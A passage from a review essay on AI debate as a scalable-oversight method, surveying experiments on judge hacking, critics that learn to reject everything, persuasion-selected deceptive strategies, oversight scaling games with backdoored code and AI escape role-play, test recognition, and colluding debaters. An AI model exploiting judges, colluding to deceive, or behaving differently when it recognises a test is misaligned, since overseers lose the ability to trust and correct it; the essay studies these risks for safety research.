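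This is some of the best evidence that longer debates can help a weak judge. The theory predicts that they can, but most experiments have not shown it. Neither debater argued well in front of the weakened judge. Bob often invented flaws, and Alice became more aggressive in her reply. The extra round still improved the solutions she wrote at the start of the debate.

### Better answers from a worse judge

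Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, and the judge got worse while the solver's answers became more accurate. The debater was an openly available Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, the solver's final accuracy was higher than in a comparison run without a critic and lower than in one that used true labels, much as in the Google DeepMind experiment.

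After about 50 training steps, however, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge as large as the debaters deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

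A judge with low accuracy can still train a better solver. Suppose that 80% of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It is right 82% of the time. Now suppose the critic's attacks reduce those acceptance rates to 20% and 5%. The judge is right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution is four times as likely to receive a reward as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the same general point that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. If the critic won every time, though, correct and wrong solutions would receive the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

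Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the other team's Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could assess most of the solutions. They think this is why that team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems in their own experiment left Alice room to improve as both a solver and a critic. They also used more capable models and updated all of the models' parameters in training.

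This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in too many ways to confirm it. The other team blames the rules of its debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. Bob had both advantages in the main Google DeepMind runs, where the judge remained stable, so these rules do not always cause the problem. But he also had a strict word limit, and without one he too learned to win regardless of the truth. The experiments may therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Carro and colleagues, who review both, call debate a promising way to train models but say that preventing models from exploiting the judge is still an open challenge.

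### How close training comes to equilibrium

Two debaters can improve at the same pace while their win rate stays stable. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues had Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and had Bob debate such versions of Alice. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and old strategies did not appear to return and beat newer ones.

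That is consistent with an equilibrium but is not strong evidence of one, because the test covered only opponents from nearby points in the same run. A strategy that neither player had tried might still have won. A harder test would be to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her, as Buhl and colleagues suggest for the debate safety case. The theory also requires both players to try as hard as they can to win. Kenton and colleagues note that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they hope to begin debate training before a model is inclined to do that.

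Training can also fail long before equilibrium matters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other estimates their probabilities. The questions were about long stories, and a stronger model checked the final claims.

Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its original behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near one half.

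Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn from incentives that work at equilibrium, and argue that this failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment is too limited to establish that the failure is structural. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 steps took four days. They also trained the estimator to match the checker's labels, whereas in the theoretical game it earns the opposite of the prover's reward. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment provides little evidence about how the protocol would behave near equilibrium. But it shows that a proof about equilibrium can be of little use to a developer whose models never get close to it.

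### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair of solution and critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best of n solutions according to the judge, and the critic submitted the best of m critiques.

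If the judge ranks N solutions from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n selection picks the solution with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% in a random draw. Increasing n optimises the solver more strongly for the judge's approval, and increasing m does the same for the critic, so the researchers could study each player separately.

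On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made the judge more likely to accept them but lowered their accuracy. On visual logic puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and counteracted the judge hacking seen on programs. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. The gains on programs and puzzles were larger than those from letting the solver reason at greater length.

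Selecting the most effective critiques, however, made almost no difference to accuracy. An ordinary critic, told to attack the solution and never concede, did about as well as an optimised one. If this held for real training, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid much of the training cost and the risk of judge hacking. But when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not learn alongside Alice, they got results no better, and sometimes worse, than with no critic. They concluded that training both together was essential.

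The disagreement has several possible explanations. The main selection experiment used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic. It also chose among solutions to one question at a time, so the solver could not learn a trick that works on every question. In the mathematics experiment, training against a fixed judge was so damaging because the solver learned such tricks. A trained critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to get past an untrained one. Neither group has tested this directly.

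One of the published examples also shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict and still contain an error. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The critic tested it on a three-point tree, with the walk starting at the middle point. The program's formula gives 6, and the critic said the correct answer was 4, which completely convinced the judge that the program was wrong. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour.

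### Rewarding persuasion or truth

Debate rewards a model for persuading the judge because the developer has no answer key. With a key, the developer could instead reward accuracy directly. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared the two approaches in debates about hidden stories. They improved the instructions given to the debaters and left the models unchanged. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the worse half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. One version kept instructions that helped a debater win, while the other kept pairs of instructions that helped the judge choose the correct answer.

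Instructions selected for persuasion usually did about as well on new questions as on the ones used to select them, while those selected for truth more often did worse. The largest difference between the two kinds of instructions was 13.94 percentage points, but it came from the smallest model and a selection set of only three questions, where overfitting is hard to avoid. With 100 questions, the differences were between about half a point and three points, and for the medium-sized model they favoured selection for truth. A small drop on new questions also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a strategy can do equally badly on both sets.

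In one set of debates, strategies with higher persuasion ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation is probably weaker among competent debaters, because that figure includes a group of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad.

The strategy ratings give more reason for caution. Strategies based on rational argument had the highest ratings for most of one run, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive strategies began as instructions to lie, invent data or manipulate, but by the end most were instructions to claim great expertise and overwhelming support. Reedi and colleagues warn against selecting for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception. The run stopped after 20 generations, so it is unclear whether the judge's accuracy would have kept rising with deceptive strategies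 in the lead.

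## Whether findings on simple tasks carry over to advanced systems

Irving and Askell hoped that relative results would carry over to advanced AI more easily than absolute ones. They did not argue for this in detail in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, but a natural argument is that if harder questions reduce judges' accuracy by about the same amount under every protocol, the best protocol on easy questions will also be the best on hard ones. Similarly, bathroom scales that read two kilograms too high give the wrong weight for every suitcase but still show which of two is heavier.

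They also did not expect experiments with human debaters to settle which protocol to use. The experiments only had to shorten the list, and researchers could test the remaining protocols on AI systems once those systems could debate.

A commenter on an online forum doubted both parts of this plan. Advanced AI systems will probably have very different strengths from people, so the best debate structure for humans may not be the best one for AI. The commenter also asked why tests on real AI systems would be safe to run and safe to rely on. If they aren't, researchers need to shorten the list much further before such systems exist, which would probably take strong theory, with experiments as a further check.

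One of Irving and Askell's trials supports the first objection. Two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only a pixel or two. The honest debater usually won. But the judge could also spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. This rule would probably improve debate in an experiment with people. A language model can invent details as fast as it can report them, so the improvement could disappear once the debaters were AI systems.

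Irving and Askell expected negative results to be easier to trust than positive ones, since they thought alignment would become harder as AI advanced. But a failure may only show that the debaters or the judge were not yet good enough. Debate failed in the 2022 reading experiments and in early GPT-4 tests where nothing was hidden from the judge, but Elasky and colleagues later found large gains with newer models on tasks where the judge could also see everything.

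### When a ranking survives

Let g be the capability gap between the debaters and the judge, and let acc_A(g) and acc_B(g) be the judge's accuracy under two protocols at that gap. The lead of A over B is

L(g) = acc_A(g) − acc_B(g).

Suppose an experiment at gap g₀ finds that A is better. The ranking transfers to a larger gap g₁ if L(g₁) is still positive. An absolute claim about A transfers if acc_A(g₁) is still at least 1 − ε, where ε is the highest error rate the claim allows.

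If accuracy falls by f_A under protocol A and by f_B under protocol B between the two gaps, the ranking survives when

f_A − f_B < L(g₀),

and the absolute claim survives when

f_A ≤ acc_A(g₀) − (1 − ε).

A drop in accuracy that affects both protocols equally can break the absolute claim but cannot reverse the ranking, and to that extent Irving and Askell's hope is right. An unequal drop can reverse the ranking. Suppose judges are right 99% of the time under protocol A and 98% under protocol B, and the absolute claim requires 95%. If A's accuracy falls by two points and B's stays the same, the ranking reverses while the absolute claim still holds.

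A ranking can also hold for advanced systems but be of little use to developers. If accuracy under both protocols falls towards the 50% expected from random guessing, a ten-point lead may shrink to one point, such as 52% against 51%.

### A ranking that reverses

The cooperative protocol of Jiang and colleagues, in which either model may adopt the other's answer, shows how two accuracy lines could cross. They prove that cooperation is at least as accurate as debate when the judge's ability is below some threshold, provided that both models' confidence roughly matches how often they are right. We can work out where that threshold lies in an example with invented numbers.

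Return to the example of 100 disputes in which the cooperating models settle on the right answer 40 times and on the wrong one 20 times, and the judge accepts every shared answer. In the other 40, the judge picks the right answer with probability q, which we assume is the same in both protocols. Debaters never concede, so

acc(debate) = q, and acc(cooperation) = 0.4 + 0.4q.

Harder questions make the judge worse at choosing between the two answers, so q falls as we move down the table:

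| Judge's chance of settling a dispute correctly (q) | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with cooperation | Debate's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | +8 |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | +2 |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | −4 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | −10 |

The lines cross at q = 2/3, the share of the models' agreements that are correct (40 out of 60). An experimenter who used easy questions would see debate win by a wide margin and recommend it, but it would be the wrong choice for hard questions.

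Suppose a developer had also claimed that debate is at least 75% accurate. If q is between 67% and 75%, this absolute claim is false but the relative claim about the ranking is still true, as Irving and Askell hoped. If q is below 67%, both claims are false.

The example holds the models' agreements fixed, but harder questions would probably affect those too. If the models agreed on the right answer 30 times and the wrong one 30 times, the lines would meet only at q = 50%, and debate would never be worse. The result therefore depends on how the models' mistakes change with difficulty, which is hard to know in advance.

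An experimenter could in principle predict the reversal from a shrinking lead, but detecting the decline would take a large sample. Experiments at q = 90% and q = 80% should find leads of 14 and 8 points. With 300 questions for each protocol at each level, the 95% interval for that six-point decline runs from about −3 to 15 points, which is consistent with a steady lead. An 80% chance of detecting the decline would take about 1,400 questions for each protocol at each level. Even then, the experimenter would have to assume that the lead keeps shrinking at the same rate.

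Debate's measured lead varies a good deal. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, a different judge and simpler instructions almost erased debate's lead over consultancy. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates made people more accurate and some small AI models less accurate. Researchers often use weak AI judges in place of people, and this result suggests that doing so can reverse the measured effect of debate.

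Carro and colleagues also tested a much narrower kind of transfer, in which people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original claim before the debate and 58.4% on the related claim after it. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the reported p-value of 1.0 provides little support for that conclusion.

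### What changes between the experiment and the target

Advanced systems differ from today's experiments in at least four ways that could affect the two protocols in a comparison unequally.

Debate experiments need questions with known answers, which excludes most of the questions debate is meant for. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Their judgement is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new and much larger one.

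Debate would break such a question into smaller ones, but some of those would also call for judgement, and experts might disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking the question up can still help if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original. It is unclear whether that is true of alignment research.

Combining the smaller answers is also difficult because their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols do not handle such correlations adequately. Prover-estimator debate can represent correlations among the few subclaims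 in each round, but a safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers.

Judges in current experiments are usually either people judging models that are better informed but not vastly more capable than they are, or AI models slightly less capable than the debaters. A larger capability gap makes it harder for the judge to follow the argument and easier for a debater to find the judge's weaknesses.

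**Optimisation pressure.** Most debaters in experiments follow a prompt, but a trained debater can learn to exploit the judge. The solver did this in Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, and did it fastest when the judge was weakened.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes 72 of the 80 mistakes that reviewers catch and none of the other 20, the system now makes only 28 mistakes, but reviewers catch just 8 of them, or 29%. The 80% detection rate measured before training would then greatly overstate the share of the improved system's mistakes that reviewers catch.

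An AI system that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models may also pick up clues that no human reviewer would think to look for.

Comparing two protocols does not solve this problem. If the debaters do not try to mislead the judge during the experiment, both protocols will look accurate, and their ranking will depend on how well they help a judge understand honest advisers. The ranking that matters for safety could be different. This part of the forum reader's objection is the more serious one because running more tests of the same kind would not answer it.

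Experiments have mostly changed these conditions one at a time. In its runs, Google DeepMind trained the debaters but used problems with known answers and an AI judge, while Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters. The conditions may also interact, because a wider gap leaves more weaknesses for optimisation to exploit and the lack of an answer key makes the damage harder to notice.

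### Measuring success against the capability gap

The gap is the easiest of these conditions to vary on purpose. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. They also studied three other games:

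- **Mafia**, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer.
- **Backdoor Code**, in which one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames**, a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it.

They played each model against the others in both roles and recorded how often the Guard won. From these results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, rise in a straight line for more capable ones, and level off once a model played as well as possible.

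For debate, Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four existing tests. On three, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' rating stayed about level regardless of capability. On the fourth, neither the judges' rating nor the debaters' changed much. The researchers find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could hold up against very persuasive debaters. But they also say that a level debater rating is what one would expect from a contest. When both debaters improve, the one defending the right answer gets better too.

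Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. The better judges may have scored higher because they knew more of the answers or read more carefully, without being any better at evaluating a debate.

Engels and colleagues then used their fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. That model then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

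An invented game illustrates the trade-off. It favours the Guard by 400 Elo points when the players are equally capable. The goal is to oversee a system 400 points above the first trusted model, and skill at the game rises one point for every point of general Elo.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
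| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |

Two steps are better than one because each overseer faces a smaller gap. A third step makes each gap even smaller, but it also adds another chance to fail. The absolute error rate therefore still matters when the steps are small. Even with a 99% chance of success at each step, a chain of ten steps would fail almost 10% of the time.

For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

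Elasky and colleagues correctly cite this study as finding that debate had the highest success rate of the protocols tested, but the comparison favours debate. As Engels and colleagues note, a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400, debate's success rate is less than two percentage points above chance, which is discouraging as an absolute result. Its 38-point lead over Mafia is mostly due to a debate having only two possible verdicts.

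The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the study had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no judge faced debaters rated more than 274 points above it. To extend the estimate to a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue and that no model reaches the point where its skill levels off.

In Backdoor Code, Guards had the advantage among weaker models, but the fitted line for Houdinis rose more steeply with general ability, so a safeguard that worked on early models could fail on later ones. Houdinis improved faster because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked at all. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

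Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games leave out much of what could go wrong. They assume that the debaters really oppose each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. The models act deceptively because they are prompted to, and have no training in deception. The calculation for nested oversight also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The curves are therefore best read as a first measurement of the gap's effect, not as a forecast for debate between trained systems.

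### Judges who know what the AI believes

Experimenters usually arrange for the judge to start with no preferred answer. But someone overseeing an advanced system may already know or be able to guess its answer, and may expect it to be right because the system usually is. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by telling participants that the AI was usually but not always correct, and testing whether some simple forms of help would let them do better than just trusting it.

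In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much as in a debate with one speech per side.

People were right 55% of the time before they spoke to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. The Google DeepMind team similarly found in 2024 that open debate helped AI judges reject a stronger model's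 wrong choices without making them more accurate overall.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had dropped its original answer and argued for the right one throughout. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question GPT-3.5, but it would not work on a system that gave false but consistent answers.

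The second study gave people more time and better tools. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

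After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of the AI's explanation may have made people trust its conclusion too. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than any of the 106 people in the main study, but the group is too small to show that people are better off without help.

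Neither study tested a full debate, and better research questions might have helped, since experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions likely to be useful. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it assigned the consultant an answer instead of letting the consultant choose one.

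Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging experiment. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people working alone or the model alone. This looked like early evidence that non-experts could oversee a more knowledgeable system.

In the new analysis, people who gave right answers on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who gave wrong answers. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

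That strategy can beat both the person and the model without the person ever finding a mistake in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with four options each, and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person would get about 48 right in total if they guessed on the other 70, and the model would get 60. Together they get 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72. With a better model that is right 95% of the time, the pair gets 96.5, and the advantage over the model alone shrinks from 12 points to 1.5. An experiment with the earlier model would have shown a large benefit from human oversight, but most of that benefit would disappear as models learned more.

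The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and conversation length made no difference on the reading test QuALITY. But because the explanation could be right, researchers need to know why a protocol worked, not just that it did, to predict whether it will keep working.

### Three ways to test debate in advance

UK AISI describes three strategies for gathering evidence now about systems that do not yet exist.

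Sandwiching, which tests whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert, is the most familiar approach. It measures accuracy directly and can use realistic tasks such as writing software. UK AISI worries that tasks people can easily oversee may be "unusually amenable to alignment methods" and so hide how those methods fail.

This worry is reasonable because sandwiching uses only questions that experts can answer. For an expert to know the right answer, there usually has to be an argument for it that a person can follow, and debate needs such an argument too. Sandwiching therefore selects questions that already meet one of debate's main requirements. It leaves out questions that only an AI system could answer, for reasons nobody could explain to a human judge. A larger sample would not correct this bias, because its questions would be selected in the same way.

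Another strategy is to test the assumptions behind a theory of why debate should work on tasks beyond human ability. Prover-estimator debate, for example, requires stable arguments. UK AISI proposes two tests that don't require a superhuman debater. One is to check stability by making small changes to the answers within an argument and measuring how much the conclusion changes. The other is to build a set of questions to find out whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems.

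This approach responds to the forum reader's call for strong theory, and it could support an absolute claim about tasks without an answer key. Its weakness is that the assumptions must also hold for later systems. An experiment can show that today's debaters mostly use stable arguments, but stronger debaters might rely on other kinds. Researchers can partly address this by choosing assumptions that are easier to defend. A member of the UK AISI team suggests replacing the assumption that human errors are random with the weaker one that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. A protocol might then detect when errors on that share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty.

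UK AISI's remaining strategy is a stress test on deliberately misaligned models. A red team trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods within a limit on computing power. Another team then applies the alignment method, such as debate training, without knowing what the red team did. The test measures how much of the bad behaviour remains.

Of the three strategies, this one deals most directly with models that try to defeat the test. It is also much more demanding than the Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers only prompted the solver to give wrong answers. But goals that a red team adds on purpose may be easier or harder to remove than goals that develop unnoticed during ordinary training. Even a protocol that removes all the added goals has only been shown to work against one red team with one budget. Comparing two protocols against the same red team would be fairer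 than comparing them on cooperative models, although a stronger red team could still reverse the ranking.

### Machine-checked mathematics as a test bed

Some questions in mathematics are now too hard for most human judges but still have reliable answers. In 2026, AI systems write proofs of research-level theorems and translate many of them into Lean. A computer can then check whether these proofs are valid, which a person outside the field may be unable to do.

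An experimenter could show the judge a written proof, withhold the result of the computer check, and have two AI systems debate whether the proof is correct. The debaters would then be more skilled than the judge, so the experimenter would not need to hide a text from the judge to give them an advantage. This set-up meets several of Irving and Askell's requirements for a good experiment: the experimenter knows the right answer, the wrong answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and a full proof can be much longer than the debate. With enough proofs, researchers could test for very low error rates.

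The answer key would need some care because a computer check shows only that the formal proof is valid. The written proof may contain a mistake that was fixed in translation, and the formal statement may differ from the theorem the author had in mind. If a translation fails, the cause may be a false step or a bad translation. To create incorrect proofs, the experimenter could replace a step with one that a computer can prove false. But a planted error may be easier to find than one that a system learned to hide during training.

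Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only questions with clear-cut answers. An invalid proof contains at least one step that does not follow, and once a debater finds that step, the dispute can narrow to it. But a bad research plan may contain no false statements. It might measure something slightly irrelevant, overlook a better experiment, or give too much weight to convenient evidence. Two experts could agree on every fact in the plan and still disagree about whether to carry it out.

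Proofs also tend to be less stable than arguments that pool many studies, so a protocol that does badly on proofs might do better on empirical questions. The ranking of protocols could also change, because mathematics favours protocols that are good at finding one decisive error, while research planning may favour those good at weighing many uncertain judgements.

Developers also have less need for debate in formal mathematics, where they can reward a model when a computer verifies its proof. Models trained this way may be unusually reliable when they argue about proofs, but their honesty there would be weak evidence of how they argue on subjects where they have only been rewarded for persuading someone.

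Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects, with results published after the model's training cutoff, as a closer substitute for research judgement. Debaters could argue about what an experiment would show, and researchers could compare the judge's verdict with the actual result. Such projects are much scarcer than theorems, and a known result shows whether a prediction was right but not whether the experiment was the best one to run. No later result will settle value judgements, such as how much risk a society should accept in return for faster medical progress. Researchers can check whether judges are consistent, or whether they would stand by their verdicts after more thought, but they cannot calculate an error rate.
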